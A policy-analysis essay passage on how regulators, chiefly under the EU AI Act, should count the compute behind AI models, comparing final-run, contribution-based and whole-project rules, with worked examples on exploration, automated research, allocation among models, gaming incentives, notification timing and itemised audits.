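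AI agents can now do this kind of work without a researcher drawing the conclusions. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can improve a system by changing its data, its training or the software around it. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro merged two trained models in the proportions 25 to 75, and the result solved 12 of 50 validation tasks. A merger of three checkpoints solved 10, and a merger of the original two in the proportions 30 to 70 solved only 5. The agent kept the 25-to-75 version. The change in proportions was probably too small to remove more than half of the model's ability, and luck may explain part of the difference.

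Under the Commission's rule, training the two merged models counts because their weights are in the result. The alternatives reused existing checkpoints and needed no further training, and testing them was probably diagnostic work, which is exempt. The rule is harder to apply to an agent whose experiments produce only settings for the next run.

Such cases are no longer a remote possibility, since AI already leads part of Anthropic's research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers were leaving significantly fewer comments in open-source AI research projects. This is consistent with people examining less of what goes into a model, but it does not prove that they understand less, since the work may need less correction.

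Nobody seems to have published an analysis of what the Commission's phrase "lessons learnt by humans" means for automated research, so what follows is a reading of the text. Three situations need separate answers:

- An agent runs the experiments and writes a report, and a researcher reads it and decides what to do. The compute helps through a human lesson and is exempt, just as if the researcher had run the experiments.
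- An agent runs the experiments and proposes settings, and a researcher approves them without studying the evidence. A person made the decision but may have learned nothing.
- An agent runs the experiments and applies the results itself. As with the hundred automated ablations described earlier, the exemption does not apply on a literal reading.

The middle situation may become the most common and is the hardest to judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that approval means little unless the person who gives it understands the system, and proposes audits to check whether they do. The paper is about safety, specifically whether anyone could recognise and stop a dangerous line of development. But a lesson would likewise count as "learnt by humans" only if the person who approved it understood it.

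Compute outside the exemption does not automatically count. The Commission offers its exemptions as examples, so a developer could argue that automated experiments are similar enough to human research to be exempt too. But the wording favours counting them, because the general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and experiments that determined the model's settings did contribute.

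Under the Commission's rule, the invented project described earlier came to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That total excluded the ablations, the abandoned branch and the failed data experiment because people learned the lessons from them. If agents had drawn those conclusions and acted on them without human involvement, the literal reading would add all three. The total would then be 12.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and equal to the whole-project count, even though the released model could be exactly the same.

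Read literally, the rule might also cover the operations an AI agent uses to think. A human researcher's thinking involves no countable operations, but an agent with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to write a billion tokens of plans and code. That is negligible compared with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though thousands of agents writing a trillion tokens in total would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

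Automated experiments should arguably be treated differently from human research, because an agent can leave a record of each test, its score and the decision that followed, whereas it is usually impossible to count the operations that went into a researcher's hunch. The Commission's guidelines give no reason for exempting lessons learnt by humans. If the reason is that these lessons are hard to trace, it is weaker for agents. If the reason is that general knowledge does not belong to any one model, the exemption should cover agents too. The Commission could settle this by extending the exemption to lessons learnt by AI systems or by stating that their experiments count toward training compute.

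## The argument that exploratory computing shows what a developer can do

People who want discarded work to count often say that it shows what a developer can do. They may mean that exploration makes the released model better than the size of its final run suggests (the capability claim), or that a developer who can afford a lot of exploration has the means to build more such models (the resource claim).

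The strength of a model doesn't always match the resources of its developer. A large company can waste most of its experiments and release a mediocre model, yet still have enough chips to try again. A small team can follow a published recipe and get a strong model from its only run, but have no money left for another.

### The case for counting the whole project

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes the fullest published case for counting exploratory compute. They wrote it partly in reply to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, the only public guidance on the subject they knew of. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the institute funds Casper and Bailey through fellowships, so neither side is neutral.

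The main principle in the first version of the paper, dated 21 February 2025, is to count all the technical costs and compute that a developer spends on developing a model. Development includes preparing data, training and testing models, and building the software around them, but not staff, general operations or buying hardware.

Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of work that a narrower rule could miss:

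- Operations that the model could in theory have done without. Some training methods switch off parts of the network at random, for example, so the chips multiply many numbers by zero. The chips still do the work, and these methods often improve the model.
- Work that is separate from the training run, such as preparing a dataset or training a teacher model.
- Work that is not "upstream" of the final model, meaning that the model was not made from it. Developers train, test and retrain until they are satisfied, or train several models with different setups and pick the best. The paper calls the rejected branches "an integral part of the development process".

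The principle's stated purpose is to close loopholes. If a rule exempts some kinds of work, developers who want a low total have a reason to move work into the exempt categories. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that served as its teacher. Because R1's outputs went into V3's training, this is a good argument for counting the compute used to train teachers, but it gives little reason to count a branch whose outputs were not used to train the released model.

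An exclusion is a loophole only if the excluded work should have counted. Leaving office heating out of a compute total, for example, is not a loophole. The loophole argument therefore also depends on either the capability claim or the resource claim to show that discarded branches should count.

### What the principle exempts

Developers would not have to count the compute behind models and datasets that others give away. Casper and colleagues argue that the amount is often impossible to find out, and that these models and datasets set a minimum level of ability available to everybody because anyone can use them. Paid data, paid queries to another company's model and outsourced work would all count. Anything the developer itself had released for free shortly before the project, perhaps within six months, might also count. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download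 it again and leave out the compute it had already used to train it.

This exemption shows that the principle measures how much compute a developer used more than how much its model improved. If one company runs a hundred experiments and publishes the results, it counts the compute for all of them, while a rival that uses those results counts none of it, even if its model improves just as much.

The other exemption is for work that reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for threats to national security. It applies only if the work doesn't also make the model more capable. According to the paper, this is hard to judge and companies sometimes present ordinary improvements as safety work, so developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report.

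Erben and colleagues worry that thresholds discourage useful research, and the exemption only partly addresses this. A developer could test a new safety filter on a small branch without adding to its total. But comparing two complete versions of a model usually involves testing both safety and usefulness, so that compute would count.

Under the remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates where they lack exact figures, and regulators would update the standards regularly. Cost and compute would have separate thresholds, and meeting either would bring a model under the rules. Cost and compute don't always rise together, because generating data by machine takes a lot of compute but little money, while paying people to write it takes no compute.

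### What a later version concedes

The fifth version narrows the main principle to compute upstream of the final AI system, but still criticises the Forum for excluding discarded branches.

The first version was explicit that developers should count more than upstream work, and it included candidate models that were not selected as an example of work that is not upstream. If "upstream" keeps that meaning, the narrower principle excludes those models. The count for the hypothetical project with three totals would then fall from 12.5 × 10^24 to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as under the Commission's rule.

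The criticism of the Forum still makes sense for some discarded models. Behemoth, for example, is upstream of Maverick because it was Maverick's teacher. A rule that excludes all discarded branches could let a developer leave out such a model's compute just because the developer had dropped the model.

The criticism is harder to reconcile with the narrower principle when a branch only lost a comparison. If such a branch counted as upstream because its result influenced the next run, nearly all exploration would count as upstream too, and narrowing the principle would change very little.

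On either reading, the later version requires some connection between the work and the finished system. The capability claim can provide one, since lessons from a failed branch may improve the final model, but the resource claim can't, because a developer's wealth doesn't show how it made a particular model.

### Equal final runs, unequal exploration

Suppose two developers each use 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a final run. Before that run, Developer A used 10^24 FLOP on exploration and Developer B used 10^25. These amounts match the earlier example of identical weights, but this time nobody has tested either model.

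A regulator who knows only these figures should expect B's model to be stronger. B compared more options before choosing one, and it could fall back on its earlier plan if an experiment taught it nothing. But B might have explored more because it was struggling, so this is only a reasonable guess.

The figures don't show how much stronger to expect B's model to be. A whole-project count treats B's model as having taken twice as much compute as A's. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, doubling the compute is associated with a rise in a model's score from 50% to about 56%. Counting exploration at full weight therefore implies that B's model will lead by about six points, and nobody has shown that exploration of this size typically produces that large a gain.

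Now suppose both models take the same test and get the same score. How much should the regulator still expect B's model to be ahead? That depends on how accurate the test is compared with how much models vary:

weight on the history = t² ÷ (t² + s²)

Here s is the typical spread in ability among models with equal final runs, and t is the typical error of the test, both measured on a logarithmic scale of compute. If efficiency follows a bell curve on that scale, the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same developer implies a typical spread of a factor of about 4.3. On a 1,000-question test, chance alone produces an error of about 1.6 percentage points for scores near 50%, which corresponds to a factor of 1.2 in compute.

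If the regulator had at first expected B's lead to be worth a doubling of compute, this much of it would remain after equal scores:

| Typical error of the test, as a factor of compute | Weight on the history | Lead still expected for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2% | worth 1% more compute |
| 2 | 19% | worth 14% more compute |
| 4.3 | 50% | worth 41% more compute |

The history of exploration adds almost nothing to a good test, but it still matters when the test is poor. Real safety tests are probably less accurate than the top row suggests, because they cover only some abilities and testers may not bring out everything a model can do.

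Compute thresholds are meant to be used before a model is tested. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on training compute, which also recommends leaving out discarded versions, describes compute as a useful proxy until better measures are ready and as one possible trigger for testing a model directly. On that description, regulators use compute just when exploratory computing is most informative. Developers also do much of this computing before the final run starts, so they could report it in time.

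The tenfold gap between A and B is plausible. In *Amortizing AI training carbon footprint*, Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues collected figures on the share of a project's carbon emissions that came from the final run. It was 50% for the language model OLMo but only 4% for Moshi, a speech model. So for every unit of emissions from the final run, OLMo's developers caused one unit through other work and Moshi's caused 24. Emissions are only a rough guide to the number of operations, and speech models may need more experiments than text models.

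### The innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Whether exploratory computing shows what a developer can do depends on what the developer gains from it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, studied exploration that succeeded. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the compute behind every model trained for it, then added up the results.

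The amounts vary enormously:

| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic design of most language models | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step without changing its result | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Help developers balance model size against data | 1.05 × 10^23 |
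| Multi-head latent attention | Reduces the memory a model needs when it runs | 1.56 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 |

The compute used to develop an idea is a poor measure of how much it improves a model. The Transformer is almost certainly the most valuable idea in the table, and its inventors used about a ten-thousandth of the compute that went into multi-token prediction. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Most of these do the same calculations more efficiently, so their inventors didn't need to train a full model to check that they worked.

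Barnett's figures for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 4% of what Meta used to train its Llama 3 flagship and 45% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But neither company developed all 36. DeepSeek developed five of the innovations used in V3, and the published experiments for those five took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16% of V3's pre-training compute.

Barnett says these totals understate the compute used for exploration because they leave out failed experiments that never appeared in a paper, and suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much is missing. If nine experiments of the same size had failed for every one that DeepSeek published, its own five innovations would have taken 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than V3's pre-training. Adding the pre-training would bring the total to about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, still a little short of the EU threshold.

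The study also covers only the pre-training of open models, and closed laboratories may explore quite differently. It counts the first paper on each idea but not later work to confirm that the idea holds at larger scale.

Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone probably would not dramatically slow this kind of progress. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A developer that has run few experiments may therefore still have excellent ideas.

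This may be changing. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028. But the growth doesn't prove that good ideas now require more compute. Barnett found that teams with more hardware used more operations, so researchers may be using whatever they have.

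### Separating scale from technique

Mertens and colleagues offer evidence from finished models. Since their compute figures leave out exploration, anything exploration contributes has to appear elsewhere in their results. It could be part of the progress all developers share, one company's lasting advantage over others, or the differences between models that the study can't explain.

The variation in model scores leaves plenty of room for an effect from exploratory computing. Lasting differences between companies account for about 14% of the variation across all 809 models, and another 47% remains unexplained. Compared with small developers, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of each operation and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Shared progress made models about 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of the period from late 2022 to early 2025.

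But a company's advantage can have other causes. Possible sources listed in the study include better data, skilled engineers and teacher models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced training data for Microsoft's phi-4, which may have raised Microsoft's score. If so, part of what looks like Microsoft's own technique came from OpenAI's compute.

The data provide little evidence about whether a whole-project count would be accurate for OpenAI. As calculated earlier, such a count would be accurate for 2024 only if discarded work had made OpenAI's final runs about 5.7 times as efficient. The study's central estimate implies that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as small developers, which seems to leave room for a gain of that size. But the 95% range implied by the estimate's standard error runs from about a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient.

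Technique seems to matter less among the most capable models. Llama 2 was the best model at the start of the period, and GPT-4.5 was the best at the end. The study attributes a gain between them equivalent to about 7.5 times the compute to shared progress, and only a little over twice the compute to the difference between the two companies. Training compute grew roughly 5,000-fold. If the effect of a company's private exploration appears mainly in its lasting advantage, that exploration was worth roughly a doubling of compute at the frontier.

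That comparison depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. The authors repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that scale was the main cause of progress at the frontier. They also left out reasoning models, so their results may not apply to the systems developers now spend most of their effort on.

Other attempts to measure the return on experiments have not settled the matter either. In a November 2025 essay listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the debate over whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that new experiments would help most.

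### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to favour the capability claim. It was probably the first of OpenAI's numbered models to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training, using a smaller model. But the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

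Counting only the final run thus ranks GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Counting the whole project probably reverses that order, which would be correct, since GPT-5 was generally the better model.

It may do so for the wrong reason. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from the later stages of training, which belong to the final run and count under either rule. Some came from ordinary progress during the roughly six months between the two releases. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, half a year of progress is enough to match a model trained with 2.4 times the compute. OpenAI's experiments presumably produced part of that progress, as did everyone else's. The $9 billion covers all of OpenAI's research, so nobody outside the company can say how much of it helped GPT-5.

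GPT-4.5 also shows that a model trained with a great deal of compute can still be disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is a reason not to read too much into any compute total, including one for the final run.

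### Learning from the leaders

Companies can also benefit from other companies' exploration. Denain and Wu reason that developers at the frontier have to test many directions, while those behind them can skip much of that work and put more of their compute into final runs. Ideas spread through publications and rumours. Competitors can also train on a leading model's outputs, study its behaviour to work out how its developer built it, or learn that something is possible and aim for it.

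If this is right, companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax devoted a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

The evidence that copying happens at all is better. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens and the model had 100 billion active parameters, generating them took about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.03% of the EU threshold. Counting this compute would barely bring MiniMax's model closer to the threshold, although MiniMax may have gained a lot from Anthropic's research.

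Multi-token prediction spread in a more ordinary way, with researchers at Meta publishing the idea and DeepSeek adapting it for V3 after running its own tests. Those tests took 1.74 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under half as much as Meta's researchers had used. Learning from others can therefore save compute, but it doesn't eliminate the need for experiments.

The advantage a developer gains from exploration is often temporary because findings spread. Epoch AI expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, general progress provides the equivalent of a doubling of compute in less than five months.

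This objection doesn't defeat the capability claim for a new model at the frontier. A regulator decides whether to examine a model around the time of its release, when a lead of a few months may be what makes it dangerous. The objection is stronger for followers. A whole-project count would give them low totals even when they had caught up with a leader, so a regulator would be wrong to treat those totals as a sign of weakness.

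### The means to build more models

Compute used on failed experiments is as informative about a developer's resources as compute used on successful ones. A company that used 10^25 FLOP on failed branches had access to enough chips to do so, and may still have that access.

Even so, past exploration is an indirect measure of a developer's resources. A company may have rented the chips it used and since lost access to them. Another may run few experiments but own many chips that now serve customers and that it could switch to training. A count of exploratory compute would leave out that capacity.

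A count of operations can also miss experiments that only a wealthy developer could run. One of the innovations on Barnett's list, a way to divide a very large model among many chips, took a negligible number of operations. But its inventors needed hardware equivalent to about 1,500 Nvidia A100s to test it, which few organisations had in 2021.

A regulator who wants to know which companies can build more powerful models would learn more from the number of chips each company controls than from a record of its old experiments, because the chips determine what it could do next. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many models of GPT-4's size the largest data centre could train each month. Lee expected that number to more than double by the end of 2026 and to pass 225 by the end of 2027.

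Outsiders can already roughly estimate how much compute individual companies use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. A regulator with the power to demand records could get more accurate figures, and could set a test for the developer without assigning old experiments to particular models.

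Counting exploratory compute toward a model's total can also put the extra duties on the wrong product. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to explore designs for a small translation model, then trains the final version with 10^22. The project's total is about twice the EU threshold. That total reflects the company's budget, but the translation model is very unlikely to be among the most capable in the world.

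Exploratory computing is evidence of a developer's experience, which a count of its chips leaves out. A company that has run thousands of experiments has staff who know how to train large models and recognise when a run is going wrong. Much of the world's AI compute belongs to organisations outside the leading laboratories, and some of them might struggle to train a frontier model even with enough chips.

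## Gaming, shared costs and checking under each counting rule

A regulator has to apply a counting rule to companies that know the threshold, run many projects on the same chips and keep their own records. A final-run count is the easiest rule to apply under those conditions. A whole-project count prevents some ways of hiding work, but it requires someone to divide experiments among models, and it changes what the threshold means. The Commission's contribution count is only as reliable as the developer's records of where its data and weights came from.

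### Incentives to relabel work

Any exclusion gives a developer just under the threshold a reason to describe useful work as discarded. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate private synthetic data doesn't count if the experiment fails, but if it succeeds, the compute for every sample counts, including rejected ones. Suppose a developer's total stands at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and it has used another 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data that turns out to help slightly. Training on the data would take the total past 10^25 FLOP. The developer can stay below the threshold and follow the rule by dropping the data, since the released model was not trained on it. The regulator should worry about a developer that trains on the data but records the experiment as a failure.

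An inspector can test such a claim without trusting the label by tracing the final run's starting weights and input files back to the jobs that produced them. Lessons learnt by people can't be traced this way, but the Commission exempts them anyway. Automated research is a harder case, because the regulator would have to decide how much importance to give a human signature on a batch of experiments.

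A whole-project count removes the benefit of calling work a failure, because failures count too. A developer gains instead by saying that an experiment belonged to another project, perhaps a long-term research programme with no release planned. An inspector would find that harder to disprove, since one experiment can serve several projects and only the people who ran it may know its purpose. Casper and colleagues, who want a broad count, accept that basic research is a grey area because a company's research is never completely isolated. They define a developer to include separate companies in a formal partnership, so that partners can't stay under a threshold by splitting the work. Companies that cooperate without a formal agreement could still do this.

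A final-run count leaves less room for relabelling, but a developer can still move effort out of the final run and into work that doesn't count. How much it gains depends on the kind of work. Choosing among runs that differ only in their random seed probably adds little, as the Olmo 3 figures suggest. A large teacher model can add far more. Meta's Behemoth took over twenty times as much compute to train as its student, Maverick. Casper and colleagues think accounting standards may achieve little unless they close this gap in particular. A regulator worried about gaming should therefore address teacher models before discarded branches. The Commission's rule currently lets developers leave out the compute used to train both.

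Nobody knows how common gaming would be. The main example in the paper by Casper and colleagues, the $6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3, concerns publicity about a model's cost, and there was no legal duty for DeepSeek to avoid. Developers would be tempted to game the rule only if counting the disputed work would push their total over the threshold.

Erben and colleagues discuss a similar risk in their rule for mixtures of experts, which counts only the largest component. They concede that a developer could hide operations by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. Because they know of no evidence that this would become common, they keep the simple rule and suggest that regulators reconsider if it does. Waiting seems reasonable when the practice is visible in the finished model's design, but it is riskier for relabelled experiments, which an outsider might never notice.

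### One set of experiments, several models

Experiments often serve more than one model. Suppose a developer uses 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP on exploration and then trains three models, A, B and C, with final runs of 7, 7 and 1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a whole-project count, the method for dividing the exploration compute among the models determines which of them cross 10^25 FLOP. The table gives totals in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold appears as 10.

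| How the developer charges the exploration | A | B | C | Models over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (final-run count) | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| In proportion to the final runs | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| In full to every model | 14.5 | 14.5 | 8.5 | 2 |
| All to A, the first one released | 14.5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| All to C, the smallest | 7 | 7 | 8.5 | 0 |

A developer free to choose its own method would assign all its exploration compute to C. The three models together have room for another 15 × 10^24 FLOP before they all reach the 10^25 threshold, so the developer could double its exploration and still keep every total at or below the threshold. Any whole-project rule therefore has to prescribe how to allocate that compute.

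Equal shares are simple, but they let a developer lower the totals of its large models by releasing more small ones. A fourth model would cut each share from 2.5 to under 1.9. Proportional shares are harder to game this way. They multiply the compute of every final run by the same factor, here 1.5. Adding a second model of C's size would leave A and B at about 10.3, still over the line. The developer would have to add three models of that size in total to bring them under.

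Counting all the exploration compute toward every model avoids the problem, because extra releases don't reduce any model's total. There is also a precedent, since nobody halves the compute used to pre-train a base when a developer makes two models from it. The Commission appears to treat private synthetic data in the same way. Under its guidelines, a developer should include the compute used to generate any such data a model trains on, and there is no provision for dividing it among models. But the three totals in the example add up to 37.5 when the developer used only 22.5, and C ends up close to the threshold although its own run used only a tenth of the threshold amount. If exploration had used 9.5 instead of 7.5, C would cross the threshold.

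Release dates complicate any division of the shared compute. If A and B come out first, equal shares put each at 10.75, over the threshold. When C follows six months later, A and B fall to 9.5, under it, and a regulator would have to decide whether the extra duties that applied to them lapse. The regulator could instead fix each total at release, but then the first model's total would include all the exploration compute unless the developer could predict what it would release later.

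Cost accountants usually assign the shared costs they can trace and divide only the rest. Suppose 3.0 of the exploration clearly served A and 0.5 served C, and the developer divides the remaining 4.0 in proportion to the final runs. A then totals about 11.9, B 8.9 and C 1.8, so only A crosses the threshold. This is probably the fairest method, but it relies on the developer's own account of what each experiment was for.

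### How far a broader count lowers the threshold

A law that starts counting exploratory compute without raising its threshold has in effect lowered it. If total compute is three times that of the final run, a whole-project threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the same models as a final-run threshold of about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning's forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives some idea of how many more models that would bring in. They assumed that the world's AI computing would grow about fourfold a year and that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. Their central estimate was that developers would have released 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 (90% range 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (90% range 12 to 38).

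Those two central estimates are the first and last rows of the table below. The rows between them are interpolated on the assumption that the number of models changes smoothly between the two thresholds on a logarithmic scale.

| Whole project ÷ final run | Final-run threshold with the same effect as 10^26 | Models above it by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^25 | about 29 |
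| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | about 42 |
| 5.7 | 1.8 × 10^25 | about 58 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 77 |

The ratios range from the low end of the open projects' accounts to the high end of the company estimates. At a ratio of 5.7, the earlier estimate for OpenAI, a whole-project count would more than double the number of models over the American threshold.

These figures are rough. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% ranges, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their database also leaves out many less prominent models, so the increase is probably larger than the table shows. Other forecasts are even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to about 2,000.

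The effect on the EU threshold is harder to estimate because the forecast doesn't extend down to 10^24 FLOP. But in the 2023 data, 19 models were above 10^24 and 4 were above 10^25, so a tenfold ratio would have put nearly five times as many models over the threshold.

A legislature could raise the threshold to compensate. If every project had the same ratio of total to final-run compute, raising the threshold by that ratio would cover exactly the same models as before, and the broader count would only add paperwork. Because ratios vary, the broader count can change which models are covered. The laboratory described at the beginning used 4 × 10^25 FLOP for exploration and 9 × 10^24 for its final run, while the newcomer used 1.1 × 10^25 in a single run. A final-run threshold of 10^25 would require only the newcomer to report, whereas a whole-project threshold of 3 × 10^25 would require only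 the laboratory to report.

Setting the new threshold requires knowing the typical ratio of a project's total compute to that of its final run, and estimates differ widely. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 for a different reason, which is that the current one covers too many models for a regulator to assess properly. Combining that increase with a whole-project count would still shorten the list of covered models. A project that used no more than ten times the compute of its final run could pass 10^26 in total only if the final run alone had passed 10^25, in which case the EU would already cover the model.

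### When the duty to notify begins

An EU developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In its April 2025 draft, the Commission asked developers to estimate only their pre-training compute before starting the large run, since they might not yet know the rest. The final guidelines ask them to estimate the cumulative total before the run starts. A final-run count suits this timetable because the developer has just planned the run.

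With a whole-project count, a developer might cross the threshold while still experimenting. Suppose it uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a month on exploration for eight months and then starts a final run of 7 × 10^24. It passes 10^25 during the seventh month. The two weeks might even start in the first month if the developer has already approved a budget for the whole project, because it then knows it will cross.

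Such an early notice would tell the regulator little about the model. Erben and colleagues describe what developers typically know at each stage:

| Time before training starts | What the developer knows |
|---|---|
| 3 to 12 months | Design concepts, rough model size, the most compute it could use |
| 1 to 3 months | Architecture, amount of data, a preliminary plan |
| 2 to 6 weeks | Settings tested in small-scale experiments |
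| Up to 2 weeks | Final configuration and committed chips |

They favour notification at the last of these stages, when estimates are reliable but the developer has not yet used most of the compute. Earlier notice would give a regulator more time to prepare its tests, but a notice sent months earlier would consist mostly of a compute total, and some notices would be for projects that never produce a model.

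The Commission could avoid this by counting exploration but starting the two-week notification period only when the developer commits to its final run. This probably wouldn't need a new law, because the duty to notify applies to a general-purpose model, and the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. Before that run, there is arguably no model to notify the Commission about.

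### What chip records and the formula can show

Chip records include every job, but the six-operations formula covers only the runs a developer declares, so Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and compare them. They note that honest estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two, but that a difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence that the developer had broken the reporting rules.

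Discarded work can easily produce a gap between those figures. If a developer's chip records cover a whole project with OpenAI's estimated ratio, they will show 5.7 times as many operations as the formula gives for the final run. Measurement error could not explain a gap that large, but the gap would not prove wrongdoing either, because under a final-run count the developer could legitimately attribute it to experiments.

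The study also recommends averaging the two estimates, which works only if both measure the same thing. Suppose the formula gives 7 × 10^24 FLOP for the final run, while the chip records give 17 × 10^24 because the developer can't separate its experiments. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), which is 10.9 × 10^24. Its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure and is 9.9 × 10^24. The two means fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold, and both include some of the discarded work that the study recommends excluding. When two honest estimates differ by a typical factor of 1.4, the choice of mean changes the result by only about 1%.

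Separating the work takes planning. When several programs share a chip, current tools can't measure how much of it each one uses, and running them on separate machines can slow communication between them. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, and a complete log for each chip would be unwieldy, so Erben and colleagues suggest reporting averages. They prefer chip records to the formula for regulation, so they advise against excluding particular techniques from the count. Their advice to exclude discarded branches is somewhat inconsistent with this, though a branch is easier to separate than a technique because it usually runs as a separate job.

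Cloud companies could independently check developers that rent their chips, since usage records are enough to recognise a large training run and put an upper bound on its size. But they can't distinguish a full-size run that the developer later abandons from one that leads to a release. About three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, where EU regulators can't easily reach them. Some developers have no independent provider to check them, because they own their chips or belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

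A regulator could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though this seems a weak test for undeclared work. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developer, and the developer of an outlier might have hidden a training run or might have used better data. Employees are a more promising source because they know what a computing job was for, and EU whistleblower rules already protect people who report breaches of the Act.

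### Itemised reports

Financial regulators require companies to keep detailed records that an auditor can examine, and Casper and colleagues propose the same for training compute. For each distinct activity, the developer would describe the work and its purpose, show how it calculated the compute used, and justify any estimates or exemptions.

For the invented project with three totals, a report might look like this. The right-hand column suggests what an auditor could ask to see.

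| Activity | FLOP (× 10^24) | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 7.0 | Model size, number of tokens, chip logs |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5 | Generation logs, list of files the final run read |
| Abandoned branch | 2.5 | The checkpoint where it split, origin of all released weights |
| Ablations | 1.0 | List of jobs and the setting each one tested |
| Failed data experiment | 0.5 | The data files, and records showing that the final run did not read them |

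A regulator can calculate the final-run count, the Commission's count and the whole-project count from these five lines. It could collect such reports for a year or two before deciding which total should trigger legal duties, and use the data to set the threshold.

An auditor could also compare the sum of the lines with the chip records. If the records show 15 × 10^24 FLOP and the report lists 12.5 × 10^24, the difference is as large as the abandoned branch. But the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so even if a developer honestly reported 12.5 × 10^24, its chip records might show 17.5 × 10^24. Comparing totals would therefore catch a large omission but could easily miss a whole branch. Checking individual jobs would be more precise but take much more work.

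Payments offer another check. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer buying services from another company may not know how much compute those services used, but the amount billed is unambiguous. They acknowledge that reporting would burden companies and risk a leak, since a full report would describe a developer's unpublished research.

The EU requires less detail than this. A notification must state the total to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. The Commission can ask for more information and must keep what it receives confidential.

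### The burden on research

Most research teams are too far below the thresholds for the choice of rule to matter. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Including its ablations and failed start raises the total to roughly 3.1 × 10^23, or 3% of the threshold for the EU's systemic-risk duties. A university group repeating a published experiment at a small scale would be even further below the threshold.

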